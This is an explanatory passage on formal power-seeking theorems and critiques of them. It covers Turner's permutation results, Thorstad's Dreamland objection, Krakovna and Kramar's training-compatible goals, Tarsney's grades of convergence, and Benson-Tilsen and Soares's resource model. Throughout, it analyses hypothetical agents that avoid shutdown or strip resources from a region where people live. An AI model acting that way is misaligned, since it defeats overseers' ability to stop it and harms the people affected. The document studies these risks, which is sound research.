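The post's own result comes from applying the reasoning of the ten-bit example to the surviving goals. If even one of them is catastrophic, the choice of universal language can make a catastrophe almost certain or almost impossible. The post suggests choosing a language that reflects what a particular training process learns easily. For example, if a network learns sine curves easily, they should have short programs. Choosing such a language is, in the post's words, "easier said than done".

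A reader's comment on the post questions whether learned goals would be simple, since training uses a massive amount of data and the learned function could be about as complex as the information in that data. In that case, the weight of very short programs such as `return s==4` would be weak evidence about trained systems, and the comparison for complex goals would matter more, though that comparison would still need partners that fit the same data.

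In 2023 Turner added a note to his own post calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that reward functions are not goals and that their usual role is to determine how training updates a network. On that view, we could calculate the weight of power-seeking reward functions exactly and still not know what goals a trained system has.

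## How outcomes are described: states, histories and features

The permutation theorems compare how many outcomes each of two actions can lead to, and both numbers depend on what counts as a single outcome. In the first section, listing cocoa with and without sugar as separate drinks raised the café's share from 2/3 to 3/4. Listing different versions of shutdown as separate outcomes can raise shutdown's share in the same way.

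### Splitting the shutdown state

In Turner and colleagues' main example, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces that state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step but can never leave the network. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

The rest of the environment consists of two rooms, each with three states including the entrance. As in Dreamland, the agent can't leave a room once it has entered. If the agent can also stay put in any Dreamland state, Dreamland needs only three states to contain a copy of either room. The majority theorem then implies that "most" goals favour entering Dreamland, which is very close to shutdown, over entering either room, at every discount rate.

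A larger Dreamland can reach any threshold below 100%. Suppose γ is 1, all rewards are different, and there are three endings outside Dreamland.

| States in Dreamland | Permutations that put the best ending in Dreamland |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 297 | 99% |

The first row is the usual model with one shutdown state. A large Dreamland would also take little memory to build, since 40 bits have about a trillion possible states.

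Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, uses the example to pose a dilemma. Defenders of the theorem could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily prevent the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland. Thorstad argues that a threat supports claims of existential risk only if it is durable, meaning that nobody can easily fix it.

Alternatively, defenders could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but defenders who accept it give up the counting argument. The argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on the number of states. If an agent treats 297 sheep-counting states much like one shutdown state, we can infer little from that number about what it will choose.

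The first option is a smaller concession than it seems. Thorstad's agent has only one chance to enter Dreamland, because it can't come back from a room. But most machines that someone can switch off today can also be switched off tomorrow. If the agent could likewise enter Dreamland later, as on the one-way road with five stops, a 90% share for ending up there would not be a 90% share for going there now.

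The second option raises the question of whether the number of states is a fact about the agent or a choice by whoever writes the model.

### What determines the number of states

Turner had already answered a similar objection from critics, who told him that what looks like one state to us could just as well be a million states that merely seem similar. In *MDPs are not subjective*, he writes that he used to agree but now thinks this is wrong. People who train an agent decide what its inputs are, such as camera images or game screens, and which outputs count as actions. If the next input depends only on the current input and action, these choices and the rules of the task determine the MDP.

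In Pac-Man, running into the red ghost leads to one state, a particular "game over" screen. Someone could claim that this screen is really "5 googolplex" states (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). Turner replies that this claim is about how the agent's inputs encode the game, so people can check it, and that it is false. He accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

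By the same reasoning, Dreamland has 27 states if the agent's inputs distinguish 27 sheep. This determines which reward functions are possible, but it doesn't show that all their permutations should count equally. A designer who wants the agent to be indifferent between the sheep will give all 27 states the same reward, even though the encoding allows 27 different ones. If the states have equal reward under every goal, Dreamland counts as a single ending and its share falls back to 25%. Thorstad's second option concerns how to weight the permutations, which the encoding doesn't determine.

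The encoding may not produce an MDP. A robot's camera image, for example, rarely determines the next image, because much of the world is out of view. Turner thinks his point also holds for models with hidden states. One way to apply it there is to treat the whole sequence of inputs as the outcome, since the encoding determines which sequences are possible, but this changes the shares again.

### From states to histories

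Turner later extended the permutation results to agents that value whole histories. An observation history is the complete sequence of what an agent sees, and an action-observation history also includes what the agent does at each step.

Suppose an agent controls a machine for two steps. The agent first chooses "on" or "off", then presses a red or a green button. The screen shows the colour of the button pressed if the machine is on, and stays dark if it is off.

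| First action | Second action | Final screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Red | Dark |
| Off | Green | Dark |
| On | Red | Red |
| On | Green | Green |

If goals can depend only on what the agent sees, there are three outcomes, and "on" leads to two of them, so "on" is best for 4 of the 6 ways to assign three different utilities. If goals can also depend on which buttons the agent presses, each row is a separate outcome. "On" and "off" then lead to two rows each, so each is best for 12 of the 24 ways to assign four different utilities. The majority disappears because goals can now depend on which button the agent presses when the machine is off.

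The split is even because swapping the utilities of the two rows that end in "red", and likewise of the two that end in "green", turns every goal that strictly favours "on" into one that strictly favours "off", and vice versa. This works in any deterministic environment that offers the same number of actions at every step, because every first action then has the same number of possible continuations, whether or not they affect the world. Turner concludes that without further assumptions about the goals, optimal behaviour would tend to look like random twitching.

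The difference between valuing only the final screen and valuing the whole sequence of screens is clearer in longer tasks. If the agent can press a button at every step after the first, the shares for "on" are as follows.

| Steps | Final screen | Observation history | Action-observation history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 67% | 89% | 50% |
| 5 | 67% | 94% | 50% |
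| 10 | 67% | 99.8% | 50% |

The number of colour sequences doubles with each step, but there are never more than three final screens. An argument about observation histories can therefore reach Arbital's 90% threshold just because the agent runs for longer.

In Turner's example, the agent flips one pixel of a black-and-white image at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. With 10,000 pixels, death leads to one observation history and survival leads to 10¹⁹⁶, so the guaranteed share for survival is 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1).

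He also considers a version with four pixels. Survival then leads to about 3 × 10²⁹ observation histories, but Turner counts only 16 possible final images. If the agent cares only about its average reward per step over an unlimited future spent looking at the final image, the guaranteed share is 16/17, or 94%. However, the count of 16 seems too high. The agent flips exactly one pixel at every step, so after 50 steps the number of black pixels must have changed by an even number. Only 8 of the 16 images meet this condition, so the guaranteed share is 8/9, or 89%, just below Arbital's threshold.

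Chess programs show a similar effect of counting possible endings. In tests of programs that score positions at random, the ones that looked further ahead consistently beat the ones that didn't, a result known as the Beal effect. The deeper searches tended to choose moves that left their pieces more legal moves later on, because a branch with more final positions is more likely to contain the highest random score. A program that looks only one move ahead has no such tendency, since each legal move leads to just one position.

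A goal that is allowed to depend on an agent's actions can still ignore them, so the 50% column doesn't show that designers could make an agent safe by allowing this dependence. Suppose an agent cares only about the final screen and assigns utility 1 to red, 0.5 to dark and 0 to green. It still chooses "on". Its utilities over the four rows of the machine's table are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, which have 12 distinct arrangements. Six favour "off", but all six depend on which button the agent presses while the machine is off. Only two of the 12 ignore that press, and both favour "on". Counting goals over rows instead of screens adds strange goals that depend on that press, but it doesn't change the agent.

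### Records of past actions

A state can also contain a history. One critic, whom Turner quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*, imagines a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The possible futures then form a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and every state has the same power.

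Ofer, the commenter who found the error in Turner's bound for simple goals, argued that a record which affects nothing else shouldn't decide whether instrumental convergence applies to an environment. Turner agreed that with such a record, most goals wouldn't favour any particular kind of action, unless one restricts which goals count. But he thought the record was a special case because, unlike a security camera, it continues to log the agent's choices even after something has destroyed the agent.

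Ofer answered that the environment may not need a separate record. If its laws are deterministic and reversible, one can usually work out everything the agent did from a complete description of the present. The most detailed description of such a world would therefore remove the majority if all permutations count equally. Ofer took this as a reason to weight goals by simplicity. Turner wasn't convinced that this would work, because many goals that refer to past actions are also simple to write.

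This exchange makes it hard to defend equal counting by appealing to the most accurate description of the world, because the majority for survival depends on leaving some details out of that description.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Rohin Shah had already used histories to criticise a different argument about AI risk. Several theorems show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Some people inferred that a very intelligent system would pursue goals in the world, along with the usual instrumental goals. Shah objected that the theorems don't imply this, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories.

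For any policy, the construction gives the agent 1 at each step where it does what the policy prescribes and 0 at each step where it doesn't. If episodes can end early, the agent must also get 0 at every step after its first deviation, or it might deviate to make the episode last longer. Grace (2021), a post that disagrees with Shah, illustrates Shah's point with a creature that just twitches on the ground and has a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

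Shah shows that for every behaviour there is at least one goal that makes it optimal. Turner shows that when goals can value every action-observation history separately, no first action is best for more permutations than any other. Both results rely on preferences that few people would call goals, such as a preference for pressing red on a dead machine, which makes pressing it optimal.

One reply to Shah is that training usually scores systems on their results. A system that runs in circles gets a low score in almost any training environment, so training would remove a preference for running in circles. This may well be right, but it adds a claim about training, which Shah said the argument was missing. He thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, for practical reasons that don't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences.

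Restricting goals to snapshots of the world would block Shah's construction, but it would also exclude many ordinary goals. Someone who wants to win at chess without cheating cares how the final position came about, which the position itself doesn't show. Shah argues more generally that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything we care about. A realistic set of goals must therefore include more than goals about final states, but not every possible goal about complete histories.

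### Goals that a designer can write

Another way to restrict the set is to include only goals people would actually specify, an approach Turner discussed in a later post on realistic objectives. Designers reward things they can measure, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football program scores, rather than choosing a separate number for each of a trillion states. Most permutations of "eat dots" would reward an arbitrary collection of screens, and no designer would write them.

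A set of goals is closed under permutation if rearranging the values of any goal in the set always produces another goal in the set. The original theorems assume this property, but sets of goals that depend on measured features usually lack it.

Suppose the agent on the street has a caffeine sensor, and the designer can set its goal only by choosing a number to multiply the reading by. Tea has less caffeine than coffee and more than cocoa. A positive number makes coffee best and a negative number makes cocoa best, so every goal except zero favours the café. Now suppose the sensor measures temperature, and the tea is the hottest drink. A positive number makes tea best, and a negative number makes one of the café's drinks best. If both signs count equally, the café's share is 1/2. The drinks and the street are the same as in the first section, where the share was 2/3.

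Neither set is closed under permutation. For example, swapping tea and coffee in the goal "as much caffeine as possible" produces a goal that ranks tea first, coffee second and cocoa last, and no multiple of the caffeine reading gives that order.

Turner found that a weaker condition is enough. Suppose n swaps turn the smaller set of outcomes into separate copies within the larger one. The guaranteed share of n/(n+1) holds among the goals the designer can write if applying any of these swaps to such a goal that favours the smaller set always produces another goal the designer can write. With the caffeine sensor, no goal the designer can write favours the tea house, so the condition holds automatically. With the temperature sensor, the condition fails because swapping tea and coffee in "as hot as possible" produces a goal the designer can't write.

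When the reward is a weighted sum of several features, it's often easier to permute the weights than the states. Turner illustrates this with small grids. In one, the agent can go left, where it can stay in either of two states, or right, where it can stay in any of three. With two states against three, the original theorem guarantees a share of only 1/2 for going right. The left has a triangle, and the right has a circle and a star. If the reward depends only on the shape drawn on a square, there are two swaps, triangle with circle and triangle with star, and the guaranteed share for going right rises to 2/3.

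Features can also lower the share. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", survival is best for half of the permutations of any two different weights, even if the agent is alive in 1,000 endings and dead in only one.

In a third grid, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates. The squares on the left are at (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and those on the right are at (1, 0) and (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and swapping the weights doesn't change that.

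| Features in the reward | Guaranteed share when every state can have its own reward | Guaranteed share when only the weights vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle, circle, star | 1/2 for going right | 2/3 |
| Alive, dead | 99.9% for survival | 1/2 |
| Two coordinates | 1/2 for going right | none |

In the grid with coordinates, an agent with two negative weights would still go left even if the right-hand side had a thousand more squares with positive coordinates.

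The strategy game StarCraft II provides a less artificial case. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end of the game. Turner argues that if at least one resource has a positive weight, the agent learns to gather as much of it as it can, which requires surviving. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away, after which losing doesn't affect its reward. If all the weights are zero, it learns nothing and soon loses to any reasonable opponent.

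Permuting negative weights never makes one of them positive, so the claim that agents seek power for at least half of every orbit is false here. Whether the agent seeks power depends on which weights designers would choose. A commenter objected that even an agent with negative weights might attack an opponent who could stop it from getting rid of its resources. Turner replied that his conclusion was about the actual game, in which players start with few resources, not about negative weights in general. He also conceded that the analysis so far had shown only what people could have worked out without the theory.

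The same framework explains why the choice between kinds of history had such a large effect. Dropping the actions from an action-observation history removes a feature. This merges all of a dead agent's histories into one but keeps a living agent's histories separate, which creates the majority for survival. Keeping only the final observation then merges many of the living agent's histories too, which makes the majority smaller. A coarser description can therefore strengthen or weaken convergence, depending on which outcomes it merges.

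### Goals that fit the training

Training also restricts the set of goals, because some goals would have led to different behaviour from what people observed. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the trained agent's actions were optimal in every state it visited during training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of these reward functions.

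Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both compatible with that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new state where it can choose to shut down. Neither this state nor the shutdown state occurred in training, and the agent can no longer reach any state that did.

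1. Take a training-compatible goal for which shutdown is best. Swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of another reachable state that the agent can revisit forever.
2. Both states are new, so the swap doesn't affect which actions were optimal in training. The new goal is also training-compatible.
3. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If γ is high enough, the agent therefore no longer chooses shutdown after the swap.

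With n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. Nine states are again enough for 90%.

"High enough" means that the discounted number of visits to the other state is more than 1. For a state where the agent can stay, this depends on how long it takes to get there. Such a state counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps at γ = 0.9, or within 459 steps at γ = 0.99. More states therefore count towards n when the agent is more patient.

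In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that shuts down stays in that state and collects its reward forever. Krakovna and Kramar's result depends on the agent collecting that reward only once and then getting nothing. Their proof also needs the assumption that no reward is negative. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −2 once, and the only alternative gives −1 at every step. At γ = 0.9 the alternative totals −10, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown gives −1 and the alternative totals −20, so the agent still shuts down.

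The result depends mainly on the assumption that the agent can't reach any state from training. The training data then place no limits on the rewards of any state it can still reach. The set of goals is closed under the necessary swaps because, in the model, every new state is unrelated to every old one. In CoinRun, the set contains "reach the coin" and "reach the end", but also every goal that fits the training levels and assigns arbitrary rewards to all other screens. Those arbitrary goals greatly outnumber the two people would think of.

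If agents learn goals in terms of features, training constrains what they do in new situations. An agent that has learned to pursue coins will pursue them on screens it has never seen. Krakovna and Kramar start from an informal definition of a goal as a set of favoured and disfavoured features, but for simplicity they replace it with a reward function over states. Keeping the features would require checking that the reward swaps still produce learnable goals. For "reach the coin" and "reach the end", swapping the rewards of a shutdown screen and one other screen would not produce a learnable goal.

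Krakovna and Kramar's paper partly answers Thorstad. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that theorems of this kind show what could happen if nobody used any judgement in choosing a reward function, when we want to know what is likely given the choices designers will make. Krakovna and Kramar remove the goals that conflict with training. But a designer's choices don't affect the shares in their new situation, because that situation is assumed to have no states in common with training. They list this assumption among those they would like future work to relax, along with the random choice of a goal and the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

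### Reward functions and learned goals

Turner later questioned more than the choice of reward functions. In the 2023 note where he wrote that reward functions are not goals, he also warned that his earlier post could harm readers' intuitions about alignment research. Elsewhere he compares a reward to a learning rate for a single training example, because it often only affects how strongly that example changes the network. In CoinRun, an agent rewarded for getting the coin learned to run to the end of the level.

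Turner pointed readers to his work with Tadepalli, which doesn't assume optimal agents, as a more realistic treatment. But its results still require a set of settings that is closed under the relevant permutations, so the problem with features remains.

One argument for studying optimal policies anyway is that some training algorithms provably approach them, given enough time. Someone who expects a system to be dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should be able to explain why training will stop at a safe point. The theory of optimal behaviour is also much easier to develop. This is a good reason to calculate the shares, but not to treat them as the probabilities of each kind of behaviour in a real training run.

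Turner has since said that the theorems do tell us something interesting about a utility function inside an agent, which the agent uses to compare plans in terms of its own concepts. If so, his argument about Pac-Man no longer determines the number of outcomes. The designers choose which screens the network receives, but training determines which differences between those screens affect its plans. Dreamland would count as 27 outcomes for a network that distinguishes 27 kinds of sleep when it plans, and as one for a network that has a single concept of being asleep. Someone would have to study the trained network to find out which count applies.

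## Three strengths of convergence across all symmetric distributions: Tarsney's results

In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree until it reaches one of a finite set of outcomes. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. The agent has a utility function over the outcomes and maximises expected utility, and the model has no rewards or discount rates. Tarsney asks what we could predict about the agent's choices if we knew nothing about its goal. His definitions build in a robustness test by requiring each prediction to hold for a whole family of measures over goals.

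### Choices as sets of lotteries

A strategy fixes what the agent does at every point where it has a choice. Each strategy produces a lottery, which gives every outcome a probability. The agent can also choose between strategies at random, so it can get any mixture of their lotteries. A branch of the tree is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery it offers.

Suppose the only outcomes are tea, coffee and cocoa, and the agent must choose between two drinks machines. The plain machine gives each drink with probability 1/3. The boost machine has a button for each drink, which raises that drink's probability to 3/5 and lowers the other two to 1/5 each. We can draw every lottery over these drinks as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents getting one drink for certain. The plain machine is the point in the centre, and the boost machine's three buttons are the corners of a smaller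 triangle around it.

### Three conditions and three grades

Tarsney calls an agent random if its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions.

- It is symmetric, so permuting the outcomes doesn't change it.
- It is regular, meaning that every set of utility functions with a positive volume has a positive probability. This keeps the distribution from excluding any kind of goal in advance.
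- It is almost surely non-uniform, meaning that it gives probability zero to utility functions that value all outcomes equally.

The third condition excludes programs such as `return 0`, which caused trouble for Arbital's definition. Tarsney argues that a system with such a utility function effectively has no goals and hardly counts as an agent. Random agents can still be indifferent between two particular options, in which case they choose by a fair coin toss.

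He then defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two options. A ranking of options is

- weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the other,
- strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option,
- absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked option with probability 1.

Each grade has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. The grades require a share of at least 50%, more than 50%, and 100%, so none matches Arbital's 90% threshold.

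The grades cover only pairs of options. Suppose a café offers a choice of two drinks, three other shops offer one drink each, and all five drinks are different. If there are no ties, the café beats any given one of the other shops with probability 2/3. But when all four are open, the café has the agent's favourite drink with probability only 2/5.

### Four kinds of power

Tarsney takes power to be the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and he makes "wide" precise in four ways. For each of these, the table gives the strongest grade of convergence he proves when option A gives strictly more power than option B.

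| Kind of power | A gives more power than B if | Grade | Idea of the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | A offers all of B's lotteries and at least one more | Strict | Some goals favour the extra lottery, and no goal favours B |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | A's lotteries extend beyond B's in every direction | Absolute | A can always improve on B's best lottery by moving a little probability to a better outcome |
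| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | A offers more than a relabelled copy of B's lotteries | Weak | B and its copy are equally likely to be better, and A is at least as good as the copy |
| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | A's lotteries extend in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of B's | Strict | Some goals rank A above B and B above the copy |

Propositions 1 and 2 hold without symmetry. The first relies on regularity and on breaking ties by coin toss, and the second requires only that the goal not be uniform. Thorstad's objection that we learn little about actual agents from permuted goals therefore doesn't affect them.

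### One faulty button

The boost machine's options extend beyond the plain machine's in every direction, so every random agent chooses the boost machine. For example, an agent that assigns utility 1 to tea, 0.5 to coffee and 0 to cocoa gets an expected utility of 0.5 from the plain machine and 0.7 from the boost machine.

Now suppose the cocoa button is broken and gives each drink with probability 1/3. The boost machine still offers everything the plain one does, so it gives more power in the sense of inclusion. But an agent that values only cocoa has a 1/3 chance of getting it from either machine, so it chooses between them by coin toss. The boost machine is strictly better unless cocoa is the only drink worth more than the average of the three. By symmetry, that happens with probability at most 1/3, and half of those agents choose the boost machine anyway. The share of agents choosing the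 boost machine is therefore between 83% and 100%, and whether it meets a 90% threshold depends on which of the allowed distributions is used.

The absolute grade returns if the cocoa button raises the probability of cocoa slightly, from 33.3% to 33.4%. The boost machine then extends beyond the plain one in every direction again, and every random agent chooses it.

The absolute grade doesn't measure how much an agent gains. Tarsney points out that an agent with any non-uniform goal would risk a bad outcome to get more power in the sense of interiority, if the risk is small enough. Suppose an agent that values only cocoa must risk getting tea to reach the boost machine. It would accept a risk of up to 44% if the cocoa button works properly, but only about 0.2% if the button has had the tiny repair.

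Tarsney also acknowledges that an agent might care about its own actions as well as their outcomes. If some agents intensely dislike pressing buttons, no button machine is certain to attract every agent. He suggests that the other two grades of convergence may still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

### Which choices qualify

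Tarsney applies inclusion to three familiar candidates for convergence. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so destruction leads to a single lottery. If the agent could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers at least the same options. Free information never removes options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. All-purpose resources such as money and energy may even extend an agent's options in every direction, though Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

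Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also studies randomly selected desires and finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving desires. Tarsney quotes his objection that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, which makes the thesis uninteresting. Tarsney replies that elementary results can still be informative, but he concedes that real choices rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most actions close off some possibilities.

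The choice between the tea house and the café on the street satisfies neither condition. The café doesn't offer tea, and getting tea for certain is a corner of the triangle, which no set of lotteries can extend beyond. The café does have more power in the sense of permuted inclusion, because swapping tea with coffee turns the tea house's only lottery into one of the café's.

Proposition 3 guarantees the café a share of only 50%, less than the 2/3 it gets under every symmetric distribution without ties. The café still gets 2/3 when two drinks tie, because random agents choose with equal probability between equally good buildings. The propositions give sufficient conditions for a grade, so a choice can do better than they guarantee.

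Tarsney's counterexample shows why Proposition 3 can't guarantee more than 50% in general. One branch gives tea, coffee and cocoa with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between two lotteries over the same drinks, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second branch therefore contains a copy of the first with tea and coffee swapped, plus an extra lottery. But cocoa has the same probability in all three lotteries, so an agent takes the first branch if it prefers tea to coffee and the second if it prefers coffee to tea. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have taken the second branch without it.

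Permuted interiority rules out this kind of case. If a goal that favours B is mixed in the right proportion with one that favours B's relabelled copy, the result is a goal for which B and the copy are equally good. A is strictly better than both for that goal, because A extends beyond the copy in every direction. A slight change to the goal then makes B better than its copy, while A remains better than B. Goals like this have positive probability, so they turn an otherwise even split into one that favours A.

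Tarsney's example of why this grade isn't absolute contains a slip. It uses an option that offers any mixture of two outcomes, which is a line segment and so has no interior under his definition. The claim is still true. Suppose B gives tea with probability 0.8 and each other drink with probability 0.1. A has three buttons, which give tea, coffee and cocoa with probabilities

- 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05,
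- 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1,
- 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

A's lotteries surround a copy of B with tea and coffee swapped, but an agent that values only tea still chooses B.

### Why no ranking by power is complete

Proposition 5 states that if a ranking covers every pair of options and its strict part is strictly convergent, then the ranking as a whole is not even weakly convergent. The proof compares the boost machine with a "block" machine, where pressing a button rules out one drink and gives the agent each of the other two with probability 1/2.

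| Agent's goal | Block one drink | Boost one drink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easily pleased: two drinks worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one drink worth 1, two worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A regular distribution can't consist only of easily pleased agents, but it can give them 99.9% of the probability and spread the rest over all other goals. At least 99.9% of agents then choose the block machine. If agents that are hard to please get the 99.9% instead, at least 99.9% choose the boost machine. So whichever machine a ranking puts first, some allowed distribution makes agents much more likely to choose the other.

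This choice depends on how much the agent values the middle drink. If the best drink is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, blocking the worst gives an expected value of (1 + m)/2 and boosting the best gives (3 + m)/5, so blocking is better when m is above 1/3. Symmetry doesn't restrict m, because permuting a goal only changes which drink is in the middle.

Tarsney considers a numerical measure of power that would rank every pair. It is the highest probability the agent can give an event, such as "tea or coffee", averaged over all possible events. The block machine scores higher, at 0.69 against 0.65 for the boost machine, yet nearly every agent that is hard to please chooses the boost machine.

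The same machines show that strict convergence can be weak. A machine with both sets of buttons has more power than the boost machine in the sense of inclusion, but it is strictly better only for agents whose m is above 1/3. The rest choose between the two machines with equal probability. The share of agents choosing it can therefore be just over 50% or just under 100%, depending on how many have m above 1/3, so strict convergence guarantees no fixed margin above one half.

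With more outcomes, goals can differ in more ways. Tarsney describes agents that value most outcomes about equally but care about a few extremes, and so would want control over those few. Agents whose utilities cluster near 0 and 1 would mainly want to secure some outcome in the upper half. He concludes that any definition of power must either leave some pairs unranked, fail to predict choices, or use information about how the agents got their goals.

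### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks his results are more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A machine that always delivers the requested drink covers the whole triangle, so no agent can do better elsewhere. Real agents won't have absolute power, but he argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because expected utility and choice probabilities change continuously with the available lotteries.

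How near to absolute is near enough depends on the distribution. Consider a near-absolute machine that delivers the requested drink with probability 0.98 and each other drink with probability 0.01. Every random agent prefers it to the boost machine, because it extends beyond the boost machine in every direction. But the block machine can rule out a drink completely, and an agent still prefers the block machine when m is above about 0.98. If a distribution concentrates on such agents, the near-absolute machine's share is close to zero. With 0.999 in place of 0.98, the share can still be close to zero, but the distribution has to concentrate on values of m closer to 1.

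These agents lose little by having near-absolute power instead, since an easily pleased agent gets 0.99 from it and 1 from blocking. They also fall under Tarsney's exception for agents whose prospects without power are already very desirable.

His other exception is for agents that would have to sacrifice a lot for power. Suppose an agent can use the plain machine or gamble on absolute power, and a failed gamble gives it its least favourite drink. An agent that is hard to please accepts a failure probability of up to 2/3, but an easily pleased one accepts only up to 1/3, so only the first would gamble on a fair coin toss. Tarsney expects that we can learn relatively little from convergence about agents in a world like today's, where nobody comes close to absolute power and pursuing it usually carries great risks.

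### Symmetry depends on what counts as an outcome

Tarsney remarks that absolute power is arguably impossible if outcomes are divided finely enough. He doesn't examine how the division affects symmetry, so the examples here apply his definitions to cases he doesn't discuss.

Suppose the plain machine and the boost machine each use a red or a blue cup, chosen by a coin toss that the agent can't influence. If the description includes the cup, there are six outcomes, and some goals depend only on the cup's colour. Agents with those goals are indifferent between the machines. Some allowed distributions give such goals positive probability, so the boost machine's grade drops from absolute to strict. If almost all goals assign 1 to three of the six outcomes and 0 to the others, the boost machine's share is about 80%.

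Adding detail to the description can also make a fixed share vary. Suppose the tea house decides by coin toss whether to add sugar, and the description treats the two teas as different outcomes. The café's share was exactly 2/3 under every allowed distribution, but now it depends on the goal's values. It is 1/2 for the permutations of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and 5/6 for those of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0.

Someone can't avoid the choice by claiming ignorance at both levels of detail. If sugar makes no difference to any goal, the two teas always have equal utility. A distribution limited to such goals isn't regular over the four outcomes, because it excludes every goal that distinguishes the teas. It isn't symmetric either, because swapping one of the teas with coffee can produce a goal that distinguishes them.

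*Against Self-Location* (2024) discusses a similar problem with principles of indifference, which tell people to spread their confidence evenly over a set of possibilities. It argues that a principle isn't right just because it specifies how to divide up the possibilities. A rule that gives every face of a die the same probability does that, but it fails for weighted dice. A theorem can make the choice of division explicit by including it as an assumption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) does this in a result that assumes outcomes are divided into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent, identically distributed rewards across cells.

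The argument about survival also needs a particular description of outcomes. If outcomes record whether the agent still exists, an idle survivor doesn't get the same lottery as a destroyed agent. Inclusion then holds only if the survivor can cause its own destruction later and the description doesn't record when the destruction happens.

### Conditions in place of a share

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that does not use a measure over goals. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent allocates a pool of resources among them. Actions in a region can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent adds up its utilities for the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total that its resources allow.

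They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every step returns the resources it uses and at least one step produces more. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to build them. Their three theorems concern a region with a cheap lunch that doesn't compete for resources with the agent's plans elsewhere.

1. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in the region, at least one of its best strategies extracts resources there.
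2. If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, all of its best strategies extract resources there.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in the region.

The theorems state a condition on a goal and an environment, but not how many goals meet it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but they don't specify a measure to define "most".

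In their example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can permanently destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It tries to maximize the total value of the 1s, which are weighted by region. Suppose region H, where people live, has four 1s worth w each, and another region has four 0s, each of which would be worth 1 if turned into a 1. Without touching H, the agent can destroy two of the 0s and turn the other two into 1s, for a gain of 2. If it destroys H's four bits instead, it can turn all four 0s into 1s, for a net gain of 4 − 4w. This is more than 2 when w is below 1/2, so in that case the agent destroys H's bits.

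The share of goals that strip H depends on the distribution chosen for w. Half of them do if w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and none do if designers always set w to 10. Thorstad objects that designers would naturally give a large weight to the region where people live, and could easily do so.

An agent with a large weight preserves the region's 1s, which may not be what the inhabitants want. If H starts as 1010 and the inhabitants like it that way, an agent with w = 10 will still change it to 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same lesson from their example, in which the agent either uses a region's resources or rearranges the region to suit its own values. Whether the agent harms people then depends on how well its values match theirs, which the weight alone doesn't determine.

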